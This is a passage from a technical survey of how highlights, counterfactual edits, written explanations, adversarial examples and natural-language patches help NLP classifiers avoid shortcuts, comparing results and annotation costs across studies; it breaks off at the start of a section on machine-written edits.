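The most common approach is self-rationalisation, in which a model learns to output an explanation as well as a label. A language model writes one token at a time, so researchers must decide which comes first. If *x* is the text, *y* the label and *e* the explanation, the two options are:

- Label first: *p*(*y* | *x*)·*p*(*e* | *x*, *y*)
- Explanation first: *p*(*e* | *x*)·*p*(*y* | *x*, *e*)

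When a model generates its label before its explanation, training on explanations can change its labels only indirectly, through the weights that produce both. Joint training on highlights has the same limitation.

When a model writes its explanation before the label, the label can depend on the explanation. A model that describes why a script is dull might then choose "negative" for that reason, even if it has also learned a rule about horror films. But the model still has the original text as input, so it can use the shortcut instead of its explanation. It can also write an explanation that fits the shortcut's label.

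A classifier can instead take explanations as an extra input. But new texts don't come with explanations, and an explanation of a training example usually reveals its label. Researchers therefore have the classifier retrieve explanations that people wrote for other examples.

The third approach turns each explanation into a rule that labels new text automatically.

### Rules that label more data

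Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, used such rules to find relationships in text, such as which two people in a news sentence are married. One annotator explained that a pair were spouses because "her husband" appeared within three words of the second name. The method has four steps:

1. A parser with 200 hand-written grammar templates lists every rule the explanation could express. For example, "right before" could mean immediately before, or somewhere to the right.
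2. Filters discard rules that mislabel the example the annotator was explaining, label everything the same way, or duplicate another rule.
3. The remaining rules label thousands of new sentences, abstaining where they don't apply. A statistical model estimates each rule's accuracy from its conflicts with the others and combines their votes.
4. An ordinary classifier trains on the resulting labels.

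The filters matter more than the parser. Thirty explanations about spouses produced 156 candidate rules, of which 10% were correct. Filtering kept 19 rules, of which 84% were correct. Replacing the parser's output with perfect hand-made parses raised the average F1 score only from 46.6 to 46.8. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) later used a text-to-text language model for parsing, which could let annotators write less rigidly.

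The table compares F1 after training on 30 explanations with F1 after training on ordinary labels. The 30 explanations took about as long to collect as 60 labels.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | 300 labels | 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 50.1 | 15.9 | 17.2 | 41.8 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 37.5 | 44.5 |
| Kinases that act on proteins | 47.3 | 42.1 | 51.0 | not tested |

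Explanations worked much better than a few dozen labels, but enough labels worked better than the explanations. For married couples, this took between 3,000 and 10,000 labels. The small number of explanations is a little misleading, because Hancock and colleagues also used hundreds or thousands of labelled examples to tune every classifier. The explanations also didn't come from crowdworkers. Graduate students wrote the ones about couples, and the ones about diseases were English translations of rules from an earlier project.

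Rules can express evidence that a highlight can't, such as the absence of the words "married", "husband" and "wife". It is less clear whether they would remove shortcuts. In the disease task, the final classifier gave high weight to phrases such as "could produce a", which no explanation had mentioned, because they often appeared in sentences that the rules labelled positive. This helps when the phrase is real evidence, but the classifier could learn a shortcut in the same way. All the tests used data from the same source as the training set, so they could not show whether this had happened.

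### When does an explanation add information?

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, argue that an explanation helps only if it gives the model information it lacks and couldn't infer from the examples. They built an artificial task that let them control this. Each example is a list of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one number appears more often than another. The first two integers determine which two numbers to compare, and the explanation gives the information needed to identify them.

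With 5,000 training lists and 500 different codes for which numbers to count, RoBERTa scored below 65% without explanations. When it could look up explanations from similar training lists, it scored above 98%. Without explanations, it reached only 87.1% even with 50,000 lists. But when there were only a few counting rules, and so many examples of each, RoBERTa learned the rules from the examples and did as well without explanations as with them.

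The same method did not significantly improve accuracy on e-SNLI. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.0% with 5,000 training pairs, and from 91.1% to 91.4% with the full training set. This is unsurprising, because many of the explanations state things a pretrained model probably knows. For example, one worker explained a neutral label by writing "Not all babies are blonde". That sentence may still be useful because it identifies hair colour as the part of the hypothesis that matters, which is the kind of information a model needs to stop relying on a shortcut.

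Hase and Bansal tested this too by adding a second pair of numbers that was irrelevant to the label. In one version, the two pairs always agreed in the training data, so either pair predicted the label equally well. Explanations did not help RoBERTa learn which pair mattered. It scored about 75% on new lists, where the pairs agreed only half the time. A model that used both pairs would get this score, because it would be right whenever they agreed and about half the time when they didn't.

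When the pairs agreed only half the time in training, full explanations raised accuracy above 99%. Explanations that listed only the relevant pair still failed, because RoBERTa processed them as just two more integers at the end of a list. Hase and Bansal conclude that an explanation can show a model which of two features matters only if the model can already interpret the explanation. They expect models to learn this for ordinary language during pretraining, so their result with bare numbers may understate how well written explanations work.

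### Small gains on natural shortcuts

Ross and colleagues trained two sizes each of BART, GPT-2 and T5, with 140 to 774 million parameters, to give a label and then an explanation. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI pairs, and each pair appeared once with its label alone and once with its label and explanation.

The table shows accuracy after training on 1,000 pairs with labels only, followed by the change in points when explanations were added. The hard subset contains test pairs whose words suggest the wrong label. The results are averages over five random seeds.

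| Model | SNLI test set | Edited pairs | HANS | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 75.4 (+0.2) | 57.9 (+1.0) | 51.3 (+1.0) | 56.9 (+1.4) |
| GPT-2 medium | 66.4 (+1.1) | 48.8 (+0.8) | 52.7 (+1.4) | 47.6 (+3.6) |
| BART-large | 84.6 (+1.1) | 71.2 (+1.8) | 50.2 (+0.4) | 73.8 (+2.0) |
| T5-large | 84.0 (+0.3) | 71.1 (+0.6) | 51.5 (−1.1) | 75.5 (−0.4) |

Most of the changes are positive but small. The largest, 3.6 points for GPT-2 medium on the hard subset, has a standard error of 2.2. The HANS scores are close to 50%, the score a model gets by always answering "entailment", so a one-point change there means little.

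With larger training sets, explanations tended to hurt performance. BART-base and the GPT-2 models became less accurate on the hard subset, and the gap between their scores on easy and hard examples widened. BART-large did not show this decline. T5's results were mixed, but explanations lowered its HANS scores at every training set size.

Within a model family, larger models usually gained more. But size can't be the only factor, because T5-large started out about as accurate as BART-large and gained almost nothing.

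Ross and colleagues also shuffled the explanations so that each training pair had one written for a different pair. BART-large then scored 2.5 points lower on the hard subset than when trained on labels alone, so the benefit of real explanations did not come merely from training the model to produce more text. Shuffling did raise T5-large's HANS score by 3 points, which is another reason to give little weight to small gains on that test.

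The kind of explanation mattered as well. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, BART-large scored 48.3% with labels alone. Explanations of why the right answer was right raised that score by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1. The second kind were longer, but cutting them to the same maximum length did not remove the loss. Most of their words are about the wrong answers, which may explain it. The finding may not apply to every model, because GPT-2 medium improved slightly with both kinds.

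### Larger gains on planted cues

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) put the explanation before the answer and built a shortcut into the training data. From each of four datasets, they selected 500 positive examples with a cue and 500 negative examples without it. The cue might be a long text, a present-tense verb, a plural noun, or membership in a group of texts with similar vectors. In the test set, the cue did not reliably indicate the label.

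They then trained GPT-3 on these sets and on ordinary samples with no planted cue. The table shows accuracy for the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters. The scores with a cue are averages over the four cues.

| Task | No cue: labels only | No cue: explanations | Cue: labels only | Cue: explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment or not (e-SNLI) | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| True or false claims (CREAK) | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
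| Offensive posts (SBIC) | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |
| Which sentence makes sense (ComVE) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |

Explanations reduced the accuracy lost to the cue by 15.4 points on e-SNLI, 9.1 on CREAK, 6.5 on SBIC and 1.2 on ComVE. The average correlation between the cue and the model's predictions fell from 0.384 to 0.167.

A smaller accuracy loss does not always mean a better classifier. On SBIC, the loss shrank by 6.5 points, but 4 of those came from lower accuracy without the cue and only 2.5 from higher accuracy with it. In an extreme case, explanations reduced BART-base's loss on e-SNLI from 30.6 points to 2.1, but only because its accuracy without any cue had dropped to 46.2%, which is worse than guessing and left little room for a further drop.

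With a cue, explanations raised GPT-3's accuracy, averaged over the four tasks, by 1.8 points for the version with 2.7 billion parameters, 5.1 for 6.7 billion, 8.4 for 13 billion and 6.3 for 175 billion. The gain did not keep growing with size. Without a cue, explanations lowered accuracy by 13.2 points for the smallest version and 1.8 for the largest. Ludan and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to write good explanations.

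Some of these numbers are uncertain. For e-SNLI with the present-tense cue and labels only, the result is 76.0% in one table and 85.8% in another, for what appears to be the same set-up. An average gain of 13 points on e-SNLI is still hard to explain by chance, but gains of 2 or 3 points may not be real.

The method also failed on the simplest cue. When every offensive training post contained an "@" and no harmless one did, GPT-3 scored 42.6% with labels alone and 38.3% with explanations. Its predictions still followed the "@" almost perfectly. Detecting a single character is easier than explaining what makes a post offensive, and the model could write an explanation to fit the prediction it had based on the "@".

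### Wrong explanations and machine-written ones

Ludan and colleagues tested whether the content of the explanations mattered by giving each training example an explanation from another example with the same label. On CREAK, average accuracy over three cues was 68.1% with labels only, 72.6% with these irrelevant explanations and 79.7% with the real ones. On e-SNLI, the figures were 75.4%, 76.6% and 84.3%. Irrelevant explanations produced about a quarter of the improvement, on average across the two datasets. The researchers suggest that writing any explanation may distract the model from the cue.

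In the shuffling experiment by Ross and colleagues, by contrast, irrelevant explanations usually lowered accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that Ludan and colleagues swapped explanations only between examples with the same label, so an explanation could be about the wrong text but still fit the label. A control with meaningless filler would show how much of the remaining benefit comes simply from having more text to write.

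Explanations written by a language model also helped. Ludan and colleagues started with ten human explanations and had GPT-3 write the rest, showing it the correct label each time. Training on these raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations.

Labelled examples with no link between the cue and the label were also surprisingly effective. When Ludan and colleagues put ten such examples in the prompt for e-SNLI models trained on labels alone, average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.8%. Adding explanations to those ten examples reduced it to 74.4%. Where examples that contradict a shortcut are easy to find, they may be a better first remedy than explanations.

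### Why do the two studies disagree?

The strength of the shortcut probably explains much of the difference. Ludan and colleagues varied that strength on e-SNLI by adding examples in which the cue appeared with the other label. A correlation of 0.8 means the cue matches the label in about 90% of a balanced training set.

| Training data | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 1.0 |
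|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, labels only | 91.4 | 85.8 | 84.2 | 81.0 | 61.4 |
| 1,000 examples, explanations | 86.8 | 82.8 | 87.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 |
| 4,000 examples, labels only | 94.4 | 90.8 | 88.4 | 83.2 | 58.8 |
| 4,000 examples, explanations | 89.8 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 91.0 | 87.6 |

Explanations lowered accuracy when the cue was weak and raised it only when the correlation was 0.8 or higher. Some words in SNLI predict a label very reliably, but most pairs don't contain one, and a classifier given only the hypothesis still gets about three in ten wrong. Natural shortcuts in SNLI may therefore mostly be too weak for explanations to help.

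This would also explain why more data had opposite effects. No extra example contradicts a perfect planted cue, so training on labels alone doesn't discourage the model from using it. Ordinary SNLI pairs include many exceptions to each shortcut, so a larger sample gives the model more of them and leaves less for explanations to correct. But this doesn't explain why explanations became harmful in the larger training sets of Ross and colleagues. Learning to write explanations may have used capacity that a small model needed for the labels, which would fit the better results for BART-large.

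The studies also differ in model size. The smallest GPT-3 that Ludan and colleagues used has more than three times as many parameters as the largest model in the other study. Larger models should be better at interpreting explanations, an ability that Hase and Bansal consider essential when the labels can't distinguish two features.

Both studies included BART-base, and the order of label and explanation may account for its very different results. Trained on 1,000 ordinary SNLI pairs, it gained 0.2 points when the label came first, but its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 46.2% when the explanation came first. A weak model's bad explanation can mislead it about the label that follows. But Ross and colleagues also kept a label-only copy of each example and trained for up to 50 passes through the data, compared with four for BART-base in the other study. Separating these causes would require training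 the same model both ways on the same data, with natural shortcuts and then with planted ones.

### Training on reasoning in 2025 and 2026

In more recent studies, a language model usually writes the explanations, often as step-by-step reasoning before the answer. For *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 this way on 18 datasets. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer.

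Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 datasets. It rose by more than 40 points on all four sets of maths problems, but fell by 9.2 points on recognising duplicate questions and hardly changed on CR, a sentiment dataset. Zhu and colleagues found that explanations helped most on tasks where a model trained on labels alone did badly. Their fitted line for the change in accuracy is about 0.67 − 0.80 × (accuracy with labels only), which is zero when accuracy with labels only is 84%. The printed formula has a plus sign, which must be a mistake because it would predict a gain of at least 67 points on every task.

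They also replaced the explanations for three of the tasks with filler tokens of about the same length. Accuracy returned to roughly the level of training on labels alone, so the harm came from the content of the explanations and not from the delay before the answer. In 100 cases where only the model trained with explanations was wrong, 57% of its explanations were illogical, 18% missed the point and 23% restated the question. The other 2% were sound but were followed by the wrong answer.

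Zhu and colleagues did not test for shortcuts, so their results show a possible drawback of explanations but not whether explanations reduce shortcuts. This drawback is a particular concern for sentiment and NLI, where models often score above 84% with labels alone.

A model that writes out its reasoning may not use it to reach its answer. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, point out that a small model can learn to predict the answer directly from the question, then give a correct explanation with a wrong answer or the reverse. They trained models to answer after writing correct reasoning and, as a separate task, to repair incorrect reasoning. They also gave less weight to examples where the model predicted the reasoning or the answer poorly. LLaMA-2 trained this way averaged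 52.9% accuracy on five reasoning tests, compared with 44.3% after ordinary training on reasoning. Four of the five tests came from sources outside the training data, but none was designed to expose a particular shortcut.

The weighting could also increase reliance on shortcuts. An example's weight falls as *L_r* + *L_a* + |*L_r* − *L_a*| rises, where *L_r* is the loss on the reasoning and *L_a* is the loss on the answer. This sum equals twice the larger loss. Examples that contradict a shortcut tend to have a high answer loss, so the method would give less weight to the examples that could correct the model.

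In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao (2026) argues that training on step-by-step reasoning does not remove shortcuts by itself, and that examples which encourage shortcuts are hard to detect because they reduce the training loss so efficiently. Cao proposes checking how each example would change the model's weights. An example is suspect if its update does little to improve results on separate validation data and comes mostly from the answer tokens. This approach improved robustness in Cao's experiments.

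In a small arithmetic experiment, *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) found that models trained on written steps were more likely to skip a step when the problem had a shortcut. For example, if the last step is to multiply by zero, the answer is zero whatever the earlier subtraction gives. This shortcut is valid, so skipping the subtraction isn't an error, but it suggests that the written steps need not determine a model's answer.

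Reasoning can still reduce errors from shortcuts, even without further training. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) studied models that wrongly inferred drug use from clinical notes mentioning alcohol or smoking. Asking a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to reason step by step reduced its error rate from 66.2% to 33.8% on notes mentioning alcohol, and from 61.1% to 25.9% on notes mentioning smoking.

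## Which form gives the most for the annotators' time, and does the gain grow with more data?

For film reviews, highlighting seems to be the quickest useful form of feedback, since highlighting a review takes less time than rewriting it and a few hundred highlighted reviews give most of the gain. For natural language inference, no form of feedback has clearly beaten spending the same time labelling new pairs. In most cases, edits and explanations have helped less as the training set grew.

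Few studies compare the forms directly, and Hartmann and Sonntag's 2022 survey found almost none. They cite one experiment in which joint training on highlights needed more examples than regularisation and performed slightly worse. In another, highlights and written explanations worked about equally well for NLI, but the explanations came from e-SNLI, whose workers had to reuse the words they had highlighted.

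### Do people pick better words than a program?

Programs can also pick out important words, at almost no cost, so human feedback is only worth buying if people choose better ones. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by replacing the chosen words in each training review with random words, training a classifier on the result and testing it on intact reviews. They then did the same with all the other words. If the chosen words are the real evidence, replacing them should force the classifier to rely on shortcuts, and its accuracy should fall most on reviews from other sources. Replacing the other words should do less harm there and might even help.

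The table shows per cent accuracy on Yelp. The editors' words come from the crowdworkers' edits to IMDb reviews, and the words selected using attention and saliency come from the same reviews. Saliency measures a word's importance by its gradient. The highlights come from the longer reviews in Zaidan and colleagues' dataset, for which the team used Longformer, a model related to BERT that can process long documents.

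| Who or what chose the words | Classifier | No damage | Chosen words replaced | All other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | SVM | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| Editors | BERT | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| Attention | SVM | 79.9 | 75.9 | 74.4 |
| Attention | BERT | 83.7 | 68.9 | 57.5 |
| Saliency | SVM | 79.9 | 72.2 | 78.6 |
| Saliency | BERT | 83.7 | 82.7 | 53.1 |
| Highlighters | SVM | 76.2 | 59.3 | 61.6 |
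| Highlighters | Longformer | 88.6 | 62.2 | 84.7 |

Replacing the words that editors had changed lowered the SVM's accuracy by about 28 points on Yelp but only 11 on IMDb. Replacing all the other words lowered its accuracy by 10 points on IMDb and raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp, as the theory predicts.

BERT's results on edited reviews are even clearer. After training on reviews with the editors' words replaced, it labelled 69.0% of original test reviews correctly and 31.8% of their edited versions. These figures add up to about 100%, as they would if BERT gave both versions of each review the same label. After training on reviews with all the other words replaced instead, it labelled 81.0% of the edited reviews correctly, close to the 82.2% it scored after training with no words replaced.

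Highlighters also found important words. Replacing them hurt the SVM slightly more than replacing everything else, although ordinary highlights cover less than a tenth of a review. Longformer lost 26.4 points without the highlighted words and 3.9 without the others. (The paper's text calls the second change a gain, but its full results show a loss.)

Attention and saliency did not show this pattern. Replacing the words these methods had not selected hurt BERT's performance on Yelp far more, so their selections evidently left out much of the evidence. The attention weights came from a recurrent network, which may attend to different words from the ones that matter to BERT.

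Small changes in BERT's scores mean little here. Replacing a random tenth of the words that saliency had picked raised BERT's Yelp accuracy from 83.7% to 88.3%. Either a little noise reduces overfitting or the run without replacements happened to score low.

The NLI version of the test has a confound, because replacing the highlighted words often changed more of the text than replacing the others. Most pairs have only a few highlighted words, so the team kept pairs with at least ten, and many of these had far more highlighted words than unhighlighted ones. Replacing the highlighted words lowered BERT's accuracy on matched MultiNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while replacing the others lowered it to 70.8%. The team then repeated the test on pairs with similar numbers of each. Accuracy started at 74.1% and fell to 54.6% without the highlighted words and 61.9%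 without the others, so the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 7.3. Highlighted words still mattered more, but over half of the original gap may have come from replacing more words.

Both editors and highlighters therefore find evidence that carries over to new sources, at least for sentiment. The choice between them depends on how long each kind of annotation takes and how well training methods can use the results.

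### Turning highlights into new examples

Highlights usually need a special loss or a second model. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, removed this disadvantage by using highlights to generate more training examples:

1. Crowdworkers mark the phrases that support the label of a film review. Each phrase has at most three words.
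2. A language model replaces a random 5% of the unmarked words with words that fit the context. The label stays the same. The best setting made seven such copies of each review.
3. After training on the originals and copies, the researchers remove phrases one at a time to find those that affect the model's predictions most, and annotators check them.
4. If the model relies on a phrase that isn't evidence, such as a film's title, the researchers replace it in new copies of the review. If the model overlooks a phrase that is evidence, they add the sentence containing it as a new example.

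Copies weaken a shortcut less directly than edits do. A copy of a negative horror film review might replace "horror" with "crime," which shows the model that the label doesn't depend on the genre. An edit produces a positive review that contains "horror." But a copy keeps every highlighted phrase, so it doesn't teach the model to ignore evidence that an editor happened to leave unchanged.

Lu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 50 or 100 reviews and compared it with models trained on the full set of 1,707, with and without human edits. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten runs. The last column shows average accuracy across the four sources other than IMDb.

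| Training data | IMDb | Tweets | Film-review snippets | Yelp | Amazon | Average, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 labelled reviews | 88.6 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 89.6 | 84.4 |
| 50, plus copies with any words replaced | 89.7 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 91.9 | 89.7 | 84.9 |
| 50, plus copies that keep the highlights | 90.2 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| 100 labelled reviews | 88.6 | 78.6 | 80.5 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 85.3 |
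| 100, with highlights and corrections | 90.8 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 93.2 | 90.5 | 86.6 |
| 1,707 labelled reviews | 93.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 | 83.8 |
| 1,707, plus a human edit of each | 92.7 | 70.0 | 80.3 | 91.9 | 90.5 | 83.2 |

The highlights themselves seem to help. On new sources, copies that kept the highlighted words scored 1.3 points higher than copies in which any words could be replaced. Adding copies helped only up to a point, and the average fell from 86.2% with seven copies of each review to 85.1% with 23.

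The comparison with human edits overstates the benefit of highlights and corrections. The model trained on 100 reviews with both beat the model trained on edits by 3.4 points, but a model trained on 100 plain labels also beat the edits model, by 2.2. Much of the 3.4-point lead comes from the tweets, on which models trained on the full set of film reviews did badly. Without the tweets, the lead is about 1 point. Scores on tweets also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 9 points for the 50 plain labels.

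Lu and colleagues also describe their method as about 28 times more efficient than editing. Workers took 184 seconds to mark a review and 300 seconds to edit one, so marking was only 1.6 times as fast. The rest of the claimed gain comes from using 100 reviews instead of 1,707. By the same reasoning, 50 plain labels would count as even more efficient. The calculation also leaves out the time annotators spent checking the model's phrases.

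A fairer test would give both tasks the same annotation time. Crowdworkers could edit about 61 reviews in the 5.1 hours it takes to mark 100. Comparing a model trained on those 61 edits and their originals with one trained on the 100 marked reviews would show which task is the better use of that time.

The correction stage also bears on what annotators should mark. Fixing only the phrases that the model wrongly relied on averaged 86.8% on new sources, against 86.1% for fixing only the ones it overlooked. That difference is well within the noise, but *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* found the same order in image classification, where marking spurious features worked better than marking valid features, which is all that ordinary highlights do.

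### How cheap does an edit have to be?

The same budget can buy edits or new labelled examples, so the value of an edit depends on their relative cost. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) varied that cost for the yes/no questions of BoolQ. Crowdworkers reversed the answer to a question by adding or removing up to four words, and kept revising until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the correct answer. Other workers then checked the results. This expanded about 4,000 seed questions into a set of 17,000.

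If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs *r*, a group made of one seed question and *c* − 1 edits costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*. A budget *b* therefore pays for

*C* = *b* / (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*)

groups. Suppose a researcher has $900 and new questions cost $0.60 each, so *b* is 1,500. The money buys 1,500 new questions and no edits. With groups of four, it buys the following instead.

| Price of an edit | *r* | Seed questions | Edits | Total |
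|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 0.33 | 750 | 2,250 | 3,000 |
| $0.36 | 0.6 | 535 | 1,605 | 2,140 |
| $0.60 | 1 | 375 | 1,125 | 1,500 |
| $1.80 | 3 | 150 | 450 | 600 |

Suppose an edit improves the model as much as *v* new questions do and costs as much as *r* new questions. A group of one question and three edits is then worth 1 + 3*v* new questions and costs as much as 1 + 3*r*, so edits are the better purchase whenever *v* is greater than *r*.

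Khashabi and colleagues found that, with a budget of 1,500 units, edits clearly helped when *r* was 0.6 or less. When *r* was 0.33, accuracy was about 10 points higher on questions that experts had edited and 5 points higher on questions from MultiRC. When *r* was 1, with 3,700 questions in total, replacing new questions with edits made no difference on two of the three test sets, even though the number of seed questions fell from 3,700 to 951. So *v* seems to be close to 1 for this task.

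These results depend on some uncertain numbers. The MultiRC test has 260 questions, so a difference of 5 points is only 13 questions. The paper gives the gains at a ratio of 0.6 as 9% and 4.5% in one place and as 3 to 5% in another. The team spent $0.20 per edited question, but the $0.60 for a new one is an assumption. If a new question cost less than $0.33, the ratio would rise above 0.6.

Measured times for NLI suggest a higher ratio. Bowman and colleagues found that annotators took 3 to 4 minutes per premise whether they edited prefilled text or wrote from scratch, though they had expected editing to be faster. Annotators produced three pairs per premise in both conditions, so *r* was about 1. The task differs somewhat from counterfactual editing because annotators could delete the prefilled text and did not have to reverse a label with a minimal change.

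Minimal edits may be slower still. Professional annotators took 3 to 4 minutes for three pairs, or a little over a minute per pair, while crowdworkers making counterfactual edits to NLI data took about 4 minutes per sentence in pilots. That gives a ratio of more than 3, as in the last row of the table, but the true ratio is probably lower because the edits were made by crowdworkers rather than professionals. Even if the two took equal time, NLI edits would have no advantage over ordinary pairs in Huang and colleagues' results.

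*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* compared ways of collecting NLI data, giving each method the same amount of annotator time. In two of the methods, a program proposed sentence pairs and crowdworkers only labelled them. Neither produced data that generalised better than pairs written by crowdworkers. Having crowdworkers write examples is therefore a strong baseline for NLI, despite the artifacts in the data.

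### What happens as the dataset grows?

Edits also become less useful as the amount of data grows. Joshi and He trained models on increasing amounts of edited NLI data and on equal amounts of ordinary SNLI data, then tested them on MultiNLI. Edits helped only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, accuracy with edits levelled off while accuracy with ordinary pairs kept rising and overtook it.

They attribute this to the lack of variety in the edits. In the budget example, *v* falls as the collection grows. A researcher might therefore buy a few hundred edits and spend the rest on new pairs, although such a fixed mixture needs its own test.

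The evidence from BoolQ is contradictory. Joshi and He found that edited questions did about as well as ordinary ones at around 1,000 examples, but adding more edited questions lowered the F1 score on MultiRC. They suspect that the model overfitted to a few kinds of edit. Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on all 9,727 of their seed and edited questions and got 76.5% on MultiRC, compared with 70.3% after training on the 9,427 original BoolQ questions.

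Differences between the models may explain this. Joshi and He's RoBERTa did no better than guessing when they trained it on edited data alone, so it may have struggled to learn from these questions. Khashabi and colleagues' RoBERTa-large did learn from edited questions, scoring 78.4% on questions like those it was trained on. It did better on MultiRC than the model trained on the original questions, but scored 7.5 points lower on ordinary BoolQ questions (78.6%) and 1.8 points lower on the experts' edits. Training on the original and edited questions together avoided nearly all of the loss on BoolQ and gave the best scores on MultiRC and the experts' edits, but used about twice as much data.

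Other forms of feedback also seem most useful before much data has been collected. Katakkar and colleagues got most of the benefit of joint training from highlights on a quarter of the film reviews, and Ross and colleagues found that written explanations tended to become harmful as the training set grew. An exception is a planted cue that always predicts the label in training, because more labels can't correct the model's reliance on it.

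### Asking workers to fool a model

Instead of explaining a label, workers can look for examples that a model gets wrong, which is called adversarial data collection. A worker writes a question, sees the model's answer at once and tries again if the answer is right. A model that relies on a shortcut should fail on examples that contradict it, so the hope is that workers will find these examples without knowing what the shortcut is.

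Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of out-of-domain tests. The random assignment makes this strong evidence, because differences between the two groups of workers can't easily explain the result. The adversarial questions may concentrate on one model's weaknesses and leave out much of the ordinary variety a model needs to handle text from new sources. Edits that repeat one kind of change also lack variety.

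NLI offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Bowman and colleagues drew 8,500 pairs from a collection that combines SNLI, MultiNLI and the adversarial pairs of ANLI. RoBERTa scored 85.6% on MultiNLI when trained on this sample and 87.5% when trained on a sample of MultiNLI alone. But most of the combined collection is ordinary SNLI and MultiNLI data, and the model trained only on MultiNLI had the advantage of being tested on data from the same source.

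Adversarial collection may need more time, since workers can move on to new weaknesses only after the model has learned from the old ones. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) examined this over 20 rounds of writing NLI examples. Some workers wrote without a model, some against a fixed one, and some against a model updated between rounds. To keep 20 rounds affordable, the researchers used a small set of premises and tested the models on new hypotheses for those same premises. This design can show which method covers a narrow topic more fully, but applying the result to NLI in general assumes that many more premises would behave the same way.

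### One statement for a whole class of errors

Each highlight or edit applies to only one text, so the time annotators spend grows with the number of texts. Someone who notices a general fault could instead describe it once.

*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) corrects models with patches, which are statements of the form "if *c*, then *q*". A patch for film reviews might read "if the reviewer calls a horror film terrifying, then the reviewer liked it". For each new text, one part of the system estimates whether the condition applies, and another uses the statement to make a prediction. Separating the two steps should stop a patch about horror films from affecting reviews of comedies. On sentiment and relation extraction, one to seven patches matched or beat fine-tuning on up to 100 labelled examples, and were less likely to introduce new shortcuts.

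That is a very good result for a few sentences, but the count leaves out some of the work. The model needs fine-tuning before it can follow patches, and someone has to find the fault to patch. The comparison also used only a hundred labels, so it doesn't show how patches would compare with thousands of labels.

In *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), users with no expertise in machine learning looked for consistent failures in an image classifier and described them in a short text, which the system used to correct the model. Their descriptions improved worst-case performance on two datasets. The team also used the system to find 31 groups of images in ImageNet, a large image collection, that were difficult for the model, and to correct the model's errors on them.

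Annotators may need only a handful of pictures to notice that an image classifier relies on the background. It is probably harder to notice that an NLI model relies on the word "no", because each wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake and the pattern appears only across many sentence pairs. General descriptions therefore work for shortcuts that annotators can spot, while edits can also break shortcuts they miss.

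### The forms side by side

These studies used different tasks, models, annotators and tests, and few held the annotators' time constant, so the table can't support a strict ranking.

| Form | Minutes per item | Where it helped | With more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | About 1 to 4 per film review, including the label | Sentiment on new sources; some bias tests for hate speech; small gains in NLI | A few hundred highlighted film reviews gave most of the gain |
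| Counterfactual edits | About 5 per film review, 4 per NLI sentence | Sentiment and yes/no questions; sexism detection, with more false alarms | In NLI, ordinary pairs overtook them at about 2,000 examples |
| Free-text explanations | No minutes reported; a rule about a relation took about as long as two labels | Relation extraction with few labels; strong planted cues in large models | Often harmful in larger NLI sets, but more useful against a perfect planted cue |
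| Examples written to fool a model | No comparable figure | Other adversarial question-answering sets, at a cost on varied new sources | Any benefit may depend on updating the model over many rounds |
| General statements about errors | No comparable figure; one statement covers many texts | Sentiment, relation extraction and image classification | One to seven patches matched up to 100 labels; larger label sets are a harder test |

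## Can language models supply the feedback instead of crowdworkers?

If a language model could edit text as well as a crowdworker, researchers could afford far more than a few thousand edits. For film reviews, edits from openly available language models now improve a classifier about as much as human edits do. Studies of natural language inference disagree about which edits work better, and in hate speech detection human edits have worked better. All of these comparisons used much weaker models than the best ones of late 2026. Machine-written explanations also look promising, since Ludan and colleagues got most of the benefit of human explanations by using GPT-3's instead.

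### From style transfer to GPT-3

Kaushik and colleagues compared human edits with the output of four style-transfer systems, which change the tone of a text while trying to keep its content. The systems rewrote positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals and human edits | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |
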